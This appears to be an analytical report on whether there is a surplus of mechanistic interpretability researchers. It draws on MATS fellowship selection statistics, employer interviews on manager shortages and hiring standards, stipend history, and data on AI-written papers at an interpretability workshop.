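| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors | A preference for work on existing research directions |
| Universities | Iterators | Connectors | Interest in linking current models to older AI research |

Small organisations had little demand for connectors because most had grown around one founder's idea and didn't need someone else's. Many would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas.

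The labs preferred Iterators, but nearly all their roles required very strong software development skills, as Nanda also warns. Good code saves work later, when other people build on it. A fellow could therefore be a fast and careful experimenter and still not meet a lab's requirements.

MATS decided to favour Iterators when selecting fellows because employers wanted them and they were easier to identify and train than Connectors. It also estimated that an Iterator from another field can need six months or more of training, about twice the length of a typical fellowship, to be ready for AI safety work.

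### What Anthropic's interpretability team wanted

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for labs. Quoting the team's April 2024 hiring notice, they said that managers were the team's most important hire and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth. The position was hard to fill because the team wanted someone with a research or engineering background who also liked managing people and was enthusiastic about its research.

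The team member thought MATS had also undervalued research engineers. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of the team's best-known papers, would have been impossible without them. In an article on the engineering behind this work, Anthropic (2024) explains that the team first used dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, on a small model. Seven months later, the team published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several orders of magnitude larger, in which it found tens of millions of features (combinations of neurons that relate to concepts).

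This reply deserves more weight than a single comment usually would because it comes from an employer that had a large share of interpretability jobs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's team had 17 of them, about a third, and had hired 10 people during 2023.

The team seems to have grown despite the lack of managers. If it went from 17 people in April 2024 to the 40 McAleese counted in September 2025, it grew by about 80% a year, faster than the 60% used earlier as the high figure for growth in interpretability positions. However, McAleese's 40 may include people who do other safety research, and other employers may have grown more slowly.

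One of the MATS report's authors replied that managers could be scarcer than Iterators even though employers needed fewer of them. Each additional manager lets an organisation employ five to ten more Iterators, so a training programme should still produce more Iterators than managers. Many organisations also promote managers from their own staff. The author predicted that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would relax its requirements, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people management from research leadership.

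In a later advert for an interpretability research manager, Anthropic wrote that "few things can accelerate this work more than great managers". By April 2026 it had no such position open, so it may have found enough managers or promoted some from within.

The MATS author also guessed which fellows would make strong research engineers, and named those working on evaluations, demonstrations, oversight and control, but not interpretability. This may be because many interpretability fellows work on small models, which need less engineering. That would also explain why Daniel Tan felt interpretability had taught him little about large-scale experiments.

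### The shortage of supervisors

By late 2025, the shortage of managers had become the main finding. MATS reports that technical organisations don't have enough senior people to supervise the juniors who want to join. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who can do useful work almost immediately with little supervision, and turn away juniors who might have become good researchers in a year or two.

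If each manager supervises five to ten researchers, two to four extra managers a year could supervise the 20 or so interpretability fellows who, by the middle estimate, don't get a job. Employers would still need money for salaries and would have to consider the fellows good enough to hire.

The supply of supervisors also grows as researchers gain experience. If each supervisor has five researchers, and a share *f* of the researchers become supervisors each year, then

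yearly growth in supervisors ≈ 5 × *f*.

With *f* at 7%, the number of supervisors grows by 35% a year, which matches the middle estimate for growth in interpretability positions. If 8% of supervisors leave each year, *f* has to be about 9% to sustain that growth. These rates don't look hard to reach in an established field, but most interpretability researchers started only a few years ago. The shortage could ease as they gain experience, if growth doesn't speed up again.

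Some labs have responded by giving each manager more people to supervise. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. He said this team was tripling in size each year and FAR AI was doubling. Employers growing this fast want recruits who will soon be able to manage others, and they ask whether each hire is worth the extra management. Hiring managers tell him they have the money and a clear need for staff, but applicants don't meet their standard.

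Teichman found that internal headcount limits stopped some larger organisations from hiring, even though they had people with time to supervise more staff. Better fellows or more managers would not have created openings there.

Some employers may also be too cautious. In a separate set of 25 interviews, 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven organisation leaders and talent specialists described the hiring process. Some employers would rather leave a position empty than risk a bad hire. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates in a round who immediately looked qualified. Most of the 18 professionals came from fields such as policy, law and operations, so their experience may not apply to interpretability researchers.

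Whether interpretability has a surplus of qualified people depends on how much help a qualified person may need. The field could easily have more qualified people than openings if "qualified" means able to do the job after a year of supervision, but it could have a shortage if the word means able to work independently from the first week. Employers who say they can't find anyone are usually applying the stricter standard.

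### References, code and research taste

Employers who can't risk a bad hire rely heavily on people they trust. Teichman found that employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or knowing someone reliable who had, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one person put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS suggests that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as independence, speed and communication.

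This reliance on trust favours fellows with well-known mentors. It could also hide a surplus of capable researchers from employers, because those without the right contacts may never get far enough in the hiring process to be noticed.

Employers disagreed about how long they need to watch someone before hiring. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Four weeks is about a third of a three-month fellowship, so shorter trials alone would only triple the number, and employers would also have to assess more people at once.

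Teichman distinguishes safety research at frontier labs from the work of putting its results into products. The product work means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. People can't learn this outside a lab, and it usually requires years of software engineering, so labs tend to fill these jobs with their own engineers. As interpretability becomes more practical, more of its jobs may be of this kind, and former fellows would have little chance of getting them.

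Fellows also lack experience with production code, the large shared codebases that working products depend on. A research project may need only a few hundred lines that one person fully understands, while a lab engineer has to find their way around code written by hundreds of people and change it without breaking it. MATS suggests giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they could practise making changes that others review.

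Teichman thinks research taste may matter most, meaning the ability to choose promising questions, scope projects and drop failing ones without supervision. It is also one of the hardest skills to teach. In a fellowship, the mentor often chooses the question or at least rules out the worst ones, so a good paper doesn't prove the fellow could have chosen the question alone.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that employers mainly wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. Its example profile of a research lead describes a recognised expert who has taken projects from the first question to publication. It also found that employers accept a strong record from outside AI safety. BlueDot has a stake in the advice it gives, because it recommends its own AI safety courses as a first step.

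*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey of people running AI safety organisations. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough for a job, but they excluded technical research. An interpretability fellow applying for research jobs would need more.

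### How employers expect AI to change the jobs

Employers in the 2025 study expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of it. Some lab teams said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features by themselves.

The interviewees thought AI coding would raise the standard for human staff. An experienced engineer can see when AI-written code has a bad design and ask for a better one. Juniors more often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. According to Teichman, labs still want Iterators but admit that AI will replace much of their work. The labs increasingly look for Iterators with exceptional research taste, or for people who combine the strengths of Iterators and Connectors.

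This threatens interpretability fellows more directly than managers or policy staff, because many fellows train mainly to run experiments. Their training in testing whether an explanation of a model is true, by trying to disprove it and comparing it with a simpler alternative, should keep its value because checking an AI system's research requires similar work.

Kidd is more optimistic about young researchers. He argues that AI tools are so new that few people have long experience with them, and that someone who has used them constantly can have an advantage over an older colleague who hasn't. He agrees that researchers will need to manage AI systems and check their work.

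Employers and MATS disagree about who will benefit most. A majority of the technical organisations in the 2025 study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI could test new ideas quickly. Kidd predicted in January 2026 that Amplifiers would become the most wanted within a year or two, because the remaining human work would depend more on management. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, staff from 80,000 Hours' job board also expected more demand for experienced managers who can coordinate people and AI systems. They wrote it after talking to Kidd, so their support for his view is only partly independent.

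There is still little evidence from 2026. The employers' forecast of two to five years covers late 2027 to late 2030, so a fall in junior jobs may not be visible yet. According to Kidd, some companies had already started letting applicants use AI in coding interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic were still advertising much the same interpretability jobs as before, but they had sought experienced applicants for these all along, so the adverts would be slow to show a fall in jobs for beginners.

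Fellowships have not cut back. MATS has a third yearly cohort, and one field-builder who reviewed the published evidence in April 2026 expected AI safety research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year across all subjects. If 5% of them worked on interpretability, that would be 100 to 125 people, within the earlier estimate of 60 to 145. If 10% did, it would be 200 to 250, and the surplus would be much larger than the middle estimate suggests. The total comes from unpublished research and may include part-time or remote programmes that this report does not count as fellowships.

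Nobody has checked how well employers predict their own needs. When a reader asked how the 2024 study had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally assessed this, though he thought the three types were still useful. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs, which is a reason to treat the newer forecasts cautiously.

### Whether employers see too many interpretability researchers

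Neither MATS study reports a surplus of interpretability researchers. The 2024 report does suggest a surplus of inexperienced Connectors, because many fellowship applicants wanted to develop new ideas and few employers wanted to hire them. The 2025 report says that many talented juniors are entering AI safety faster than organisations can absorb them, but doesn't link this to any research area. The needs it describes, such as research taste and the ability to write production code, would apply equally to fellows working on evaluations or control.

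MATS's published interviews with employers from 2024 contain no complaints about a surplus in interpretability, but this is weak evidence against one. MATS asked employers what they needed, so they had little reason to mention what was plentiful. MATS itself decided that year that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented among its mentors.

A commenter on the 2024 report argued that if 100 people already worked on interpretability, they would have taken most of the easy problems, so each additional Iterator would add less. The commenter acknowledged that hiring more might still make sense if powerful AI was coming soon and the field needed usable results quickly.

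A co-author replied to a commenter on the report that many interviewees had said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The interviewees worked on different research agendas, and the co-author thought each agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. The co-author would have raised the commenter's figure of 100 by a few orders of magnitude. Even two orders of magnitude would make it 10,000, about 17 times McAleese's count of everyone in technical AI safety in 2025.

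The author accepted that adding more of the same kind of person brings diminishing returns. Five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector working together on mechanistic interpretability would achieve more than 30 Iterators.

They disagreed mainly about whether the supply of good problems runs out. The history of sparse autoencoders supports the commenter, since researchers put a lot of work into a technique that simple probes often matched. But new models keep producing new problems. For example, research on whether models detect that they are being tested became much more useful once models could do so. The author's argument is stronger for experienced researchers, who can find these problems themselves, than for new fellows who need someone to point them out.

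Even if the author was right about the research, a manager who would like 50 more Iterators doesn't have 50 openings. Each opening needs a budget, a supervisor and permission to hire, and the author agreed that managers and money were limited. The interviews are better evidence of how many people employers could use in ideal conditions than of how many they would hire this year.

Interviews with existing employers also miss jobs at organisations that don't exist yet. One commenter compared asking them how many Connectors they needed with asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. The answer will be low even if the field would benefit from many more companies. This matters for interpretability because in January 2026 80,000 Hours reported plenty of funding for new organisations, especially for-profit ones working on interpretability and security. A few new startups of Goodfire's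 size could remove a surplus of 20 fellows a year, but only if some of the founders hired juniors.

### Demand for evaluations

Some people who follow job adverts think demand is moving towards evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. After months of reading careers pages, the creator of an AI safety job tracker described rapid growth in evaluations, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and preparedness (assessing whether a model has dangerous capabilities). The creator divided the safety job market into five specialities, which did not include interpretability.

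The writer gave no counts and was promoting the tracker, so the size of the change is unclear. But Teichman's study points the same way. It says that expertise in evaluating language models can help an outside fellow get considered for safety research at a lab, and doesn't mention interpretability in that context.

Jobs in evaluations and interpretability can grow at the same time, and the two fields overlap. When Anthropic's researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to stop it from recognising a test, they used interpretability to make an evaluation more reliable. Someone hired to do this might have "evaluations" in their job title but spend most of the week studying a model's internals. The job tracker's creator found such borderline roles the hardest to classify, and any count of a shift from one field to the other would depend on how they were classified.

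## Selection data: whether entry standards rose or fell

The remaining worry about a surplus is that standards have slipped. A surplus lets mentors and employers raise their entry standards, but it can lower the quality of published research, since people who need to stand out have a reason to publish quickly and often. At the end of MATS's winter 2023-24 programme, over 60% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Pay and conditions can also worsen, because a programme with many more good applicants than places can fill those places while offering less.

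### Applicants for each place

For winter 2023-24, 63 of 429 applicants took part in MATS, or 15%. For summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted an offer, which is the closest equivalent to the earlier 63. On that basis, the rate fell from 15% to 5%.

For the cohorts in between, MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications:

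| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 8% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 878 | 77 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 7% |
| Winter 2025-26 | 1,296 | 98–120 (assumed) | 8–9% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 108 | 5% |

Most of the fall happened in one step, between winter 2023-24 and summer 2024. The rate then stayed between 7% and 9% for four cohorts before dropping again in 2026.

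The long-run comparison probably exaggerates how much harder it has become to get in. In 2023, people applied directly to mentors, many of whom set demanding tasks. Neel Nanda asked for about ten hours of research on an open problem, which would have put off people with only a passing interest. In 2026, everyone began with a general form, and 90% of applicants passed the first screen. A second round removed about 60% of those who remained, and the rest then applied to particular streams.

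The people who applied to streams are therefore a better comparison for the 429 earlier applicants. MATS counts 804 stream applicants in one analysis and 1,059 in another, so between 12% and 16% of them received one of the 126 offers, about the same share as in 2023-24. But they had already passed a cut that the earlier applicants never faced, so entry standards have probably risen, though by less than the fall from 15% to 5% suggests.

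Some of the growth also comes from repeat applicants. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants (26%) had applied before. AI tools have also made it easier to fill in forms. MATS found signs that applications did worse when a detector judged more of the text to be AI-written, even without an explicit rule against AI-written text.

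There is little sign that the newcomers had weaker credentials, at least until 2026. The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025-26. It then apparently fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the education levels recorded for that summer add up to only 75%, so missing answers could explain much of the drop.

### Interpretability compared with other subjects

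In summer 2026, interpretability was somewhat harder to get into than the other large technical subjects. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS grouped the streams by subject:

| Subject | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 | 6.8% |
| Capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 | 8.6% |
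| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 | 9.4% |

Interpretability streams ranked about five people each, much like streams in the other subjects, so their mentors were not unusually reluctant to rank people. They had more applicants to choose from, which fits the earlier finding that MATS had limited the number of interpretability mentors while interest in the subject stayed high.

The applicant numbers overlap heavily, adding up to 1,930 but coming from at most 1,059 people. The figures in MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* imply that the average person applied to about eight streams, and 82 people applied to more than 20. Someone who applied to several interpretability streams is counted only once among the 604, so the typical interpretability stream received more than 76 applications.

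The overlap also means that many of the 563 people whom no interpretability stream ranked had other chances at MATS, and a control mentor may have ranked some of them. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined the stream they had listed first and 24 joined one listed fourth or lower. Some people who would have preferred interpretability may therefore have started their careers in another subject before they looked for a job.

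One group, Team Shard, appears under both interpretability and control. It ranked 12 people, according to MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, so it could account for more than a quarter of the 41. The gap between the subjects could also be partly due to chance. If the applicants to interpretability and to control had been separate random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.6-point difference would run from about −0.4 to 5.7 percentage points.

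Nanda's stream is missing from these figures, and including it could move the interpretability rate in either direction. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list notice, gives a deadline of 23 December, with decisions around 12 January. The general deadline was 18 January, so the people he rejected still had a few days to apply elsewhere. Suppose he took 8 people in the end. If all his applicants were already among the 604, the rate would be

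(41 + 8) ÷ 604 ≈ 8.1%.

If another 400 people had applied only to him (a made-up number), it would be

(41 + 8) ÷ (604 + 400) ≈ 4.9%.

At 8.1%, interpretability would be about as selective as capability evaluations, and at 4.9% it would be about twice as selective as control.

### What interpretability mentors select for

MATS also tested which qualities predicted whether a mentor would rank someone. It used logistic regression, which estimates how each score changes a person's odds while holding the other scores constant. For interpretability, the fitted equation is

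ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = constant + 1.16 *M* + 0.81 *R* + 0.23 *E* + 0.21 *C* + 0.09 *S*,

where *p* is the probability that at least one interpretability stream ranks the applicant. The letters stand for mathematics (*M*), research skills weighted by their relevance (*R*), machine learning engineering (*E*), soft skills (*C*) and software engineering (*S*). Each score is in standard deviations.

A coefficient of 1.16 means that an applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics has about 3.2 times the odds, since *e*^1.16 ≈ 3.2. Someone with a 5% chance would go up to about 14%. One standard deviation in research skills multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The pattern is quite different in the other subjects:

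| Score | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |

MATS's written summary of this analysis contradicts the table. The summary describes control streams as weighting mathematics "strongly negative", but the coefficient in the table is +0.15. The table is more likely to be right, because MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes control streams as valuing software engineering and soft skills and doesn't mention a penalty for mathematics. The summary also refers to 593 interpretability applicants where the table has 604, so it may describe an earlier version of the data.

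The interpretability coefficients are rough estimates. Only 325 of the 604 applicants had all five scores, and if mentors ranked 6.8% of those, the regression includes only about 22 successful applicants. Mathematics probably does matter, but the estimate of how much could be well off.

Mathematics had little influence on which applicants reached the interpretability mentors. It makes up 7% (0.35 × 0.20) of the central score that MATS used to shortlist Empirical applicants. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compared the score's weights with mentors' choices across all Empirical streams and found that mathematics should have counted for about 23%. The shortlisting may therefore have removed some people whom interpretability mentors would have wanted, before any of those mentors saw their applications.

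Nanda's trainees are a small example of the mismatch. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* followed 23 of them through the general process. The central score would have eliminated 14, yet mentors ranked 8 of them. The mentor may have been Nanda himself in most cases, but either way an experienced interpretability researcher considered these 8 good enough despite their central scores.

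A higher bar for fellows also doesn't necessarily produce people labs want to hire. Interpretability mentors gave almost no weight to software engineering, but labs ask for a lot of it. A mathematician could win a fellowship over hundreds of other applicants and still fail a lab's coding interview.

### Whether the fellows themselves changed

The closest thing to a consistent measure of fellows' quality over time is a set of mentor ratings in MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, which cover fellows in all subjects:

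| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2025-26 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

There is no sign of a decline, and the last of the four cohorts has the best ratings. However, MATS changed its rating forms between cohorts, and mentors may compare fellows with their current colleagues instead of with a fixed standard.

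The ratings also cover a period in which the acceptance rate barely changed, so there was little reason to expect a change. The rate's two big falls came before the first of these cohorts and after the last.

Even a large fall in the acceptance rate may have only a small effect on ratings, because applications are a poor guide to how fellows will perform. Depending on the cohort, the information in them explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Suppose the true figure is 25%, which is a correlation of 0.5, and that applicants' ability follows a normal distribution that hasn't changed. The top 15% of applicants by score are on average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean score, and the top 5.7% are 2.01 above it. Cutting the acceptance rate from 15% to 5.7% would then improve the average fellow by

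0.5 × (2.01 − 1.55) ≈ 0.23 standard deviations,

or about a quarter of a point on the mentors' scale. A change in the rating form could easily hide that.

Programming tests have the same weakness. In winter 2023-24, 40% of the accepted scholars who took a coding test from the company CodeSignal had a perfect score, compared with 15% of the applicants who took it. Over three later cohorts, MATS found that the test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. This is partly unavoidable, because a test can't separate fellows well once nearly all of them have done well on it. Still, it means a programme could keep raising its required score without getting better researchers.

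These averages could hide a decline in the ratings of interpretability fellows. If a quarter of fellows worked on interpretability and their ratings fell by a full point while everyone else's stayed the same, the overall mean would drop by 0.25. The mean rose by more than that between the last two cohorts in the table, so a rise among other fellows could cancel out such a drop. MATS could show whether this happened by publishing the ratings for each subject.

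Publication rates are harder to use, because recent fellows have had less time to publish. Among fellows whose latest cohort was the main programme of winter 2023-24, 54% had at least one publication. The share was 70% for winter 2024-25, even though those fellows had a year less to publish, but each figure comes from fewer than 30 people. The share for winter 2025-26 is only 14%, which MATS attributes mostly to the short time since the programme.

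### The quality of interpretability papers

The strongest evidence of slipping standards comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at the machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), programme chairs Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee write that they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Reviewers frequently complained about spending time on low-effort papers written by AI.

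The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because their abstracts were incomprehensible or their references included egregious fabrications. They also found that solo papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 200). The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one paper rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

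Competition for too few jobs could explain this, since researchers would need publications to stand out, but so could AI tools, which make papers easier to produce. Other parts of machine learning have the same problem. A commenter at TMLR, a general machine learning journal, reported a 13-fold rise in single-author papers there in one year, and the journal's new rules limit most authors who submit only solo papers to two a year. The workshop figures can't separate the effect of AI tools from that of a surplus of researchers. They also cover the whole field, including academics who have never done a fellowship.

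Some of the growth came from wider entry rules and more interest. In 2024, the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked for papers "outlining new research". In 2026, it also welcomed papers that the main conference had already accepted, which are likely to be better than average (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*). The 2025 workshop attracted more than 600 attendees, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

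The average paper can get worse while the number of good ones grows. If half the submissions had been good in 2024 and only a quarter in 2026, the number of good papers would still have risen from about 70 to 200. The best work does not seem to have suffered much from AI writing. Arditi and colleagues ran every submission through Pangram, which detects AI-generated text. Over 90% of the papers they chose as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Pangram measures style, so it may also flag sound research by someone who used AI to improve their English.

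Peer review still filters out many weak papers, since heavily AI-written ones were accepted much less often. But reviewers have started to use AI too. By 2026, the tool flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the entire text of 17%. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both a human-written and an AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews gave these papers recommendation scores 1.38 points higher on average. If that continues, employers will learn less about a candidate from a workshop paper and will have even more reason to rely on people they know.

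### Stipends

Pay fell at first, when MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour in summer 2023 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, for winter 2023-24. In a survey, former scholars said they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% said they would have done so for nothing. MATS chose $30 because it would have satisfied 85% of them, and the saving paid for about 18 more scholars. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, then adopted the same rate for its winter programmes.

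The survey probably understated what applicants needed, because it missed anyone who couldn't afford to take part at $40. MATS had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend. The cut shows how a large supply of willing people can reduce pay without anyone intending to exploit them. Since most people would still take part for less, a programme with a fixed budget could lower the stipend and train more of them.

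The stipend has since returned to its old level:

| Cohort | Stipend | Hourly rate at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | $40 an hour | $40 |
| Winter 2023-24 | $4,800 a month | $30 |
| Summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | about $31 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | about $31 |
| Winter 2026-27 | $6,400 a month | $40 |

After inflation, $40 is worth less than in 2023, but MATS raised its monthly stipend by 28% between autumn and winter. It had recently received its largest recorded number of applications, so it could presumably have filled its places at the old rate. It also increased the computing budget, from $12,000 per fellow for the whole of summer 2026 to as much as $16,000 a month for fellows on technical tracks in the coming winter.

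These stipends are the same for every subject, so they can't show whether interpretability pays worse than other areas. In the winter 2023-24 training phase of Nanda's stream, 15 people took part without a stipend because there wasn't enough money. For winter 2025-26, Nanda planned to admit roughly 32 people, all to a paid exploration phase (*Neel Nanda MATS applications open*).
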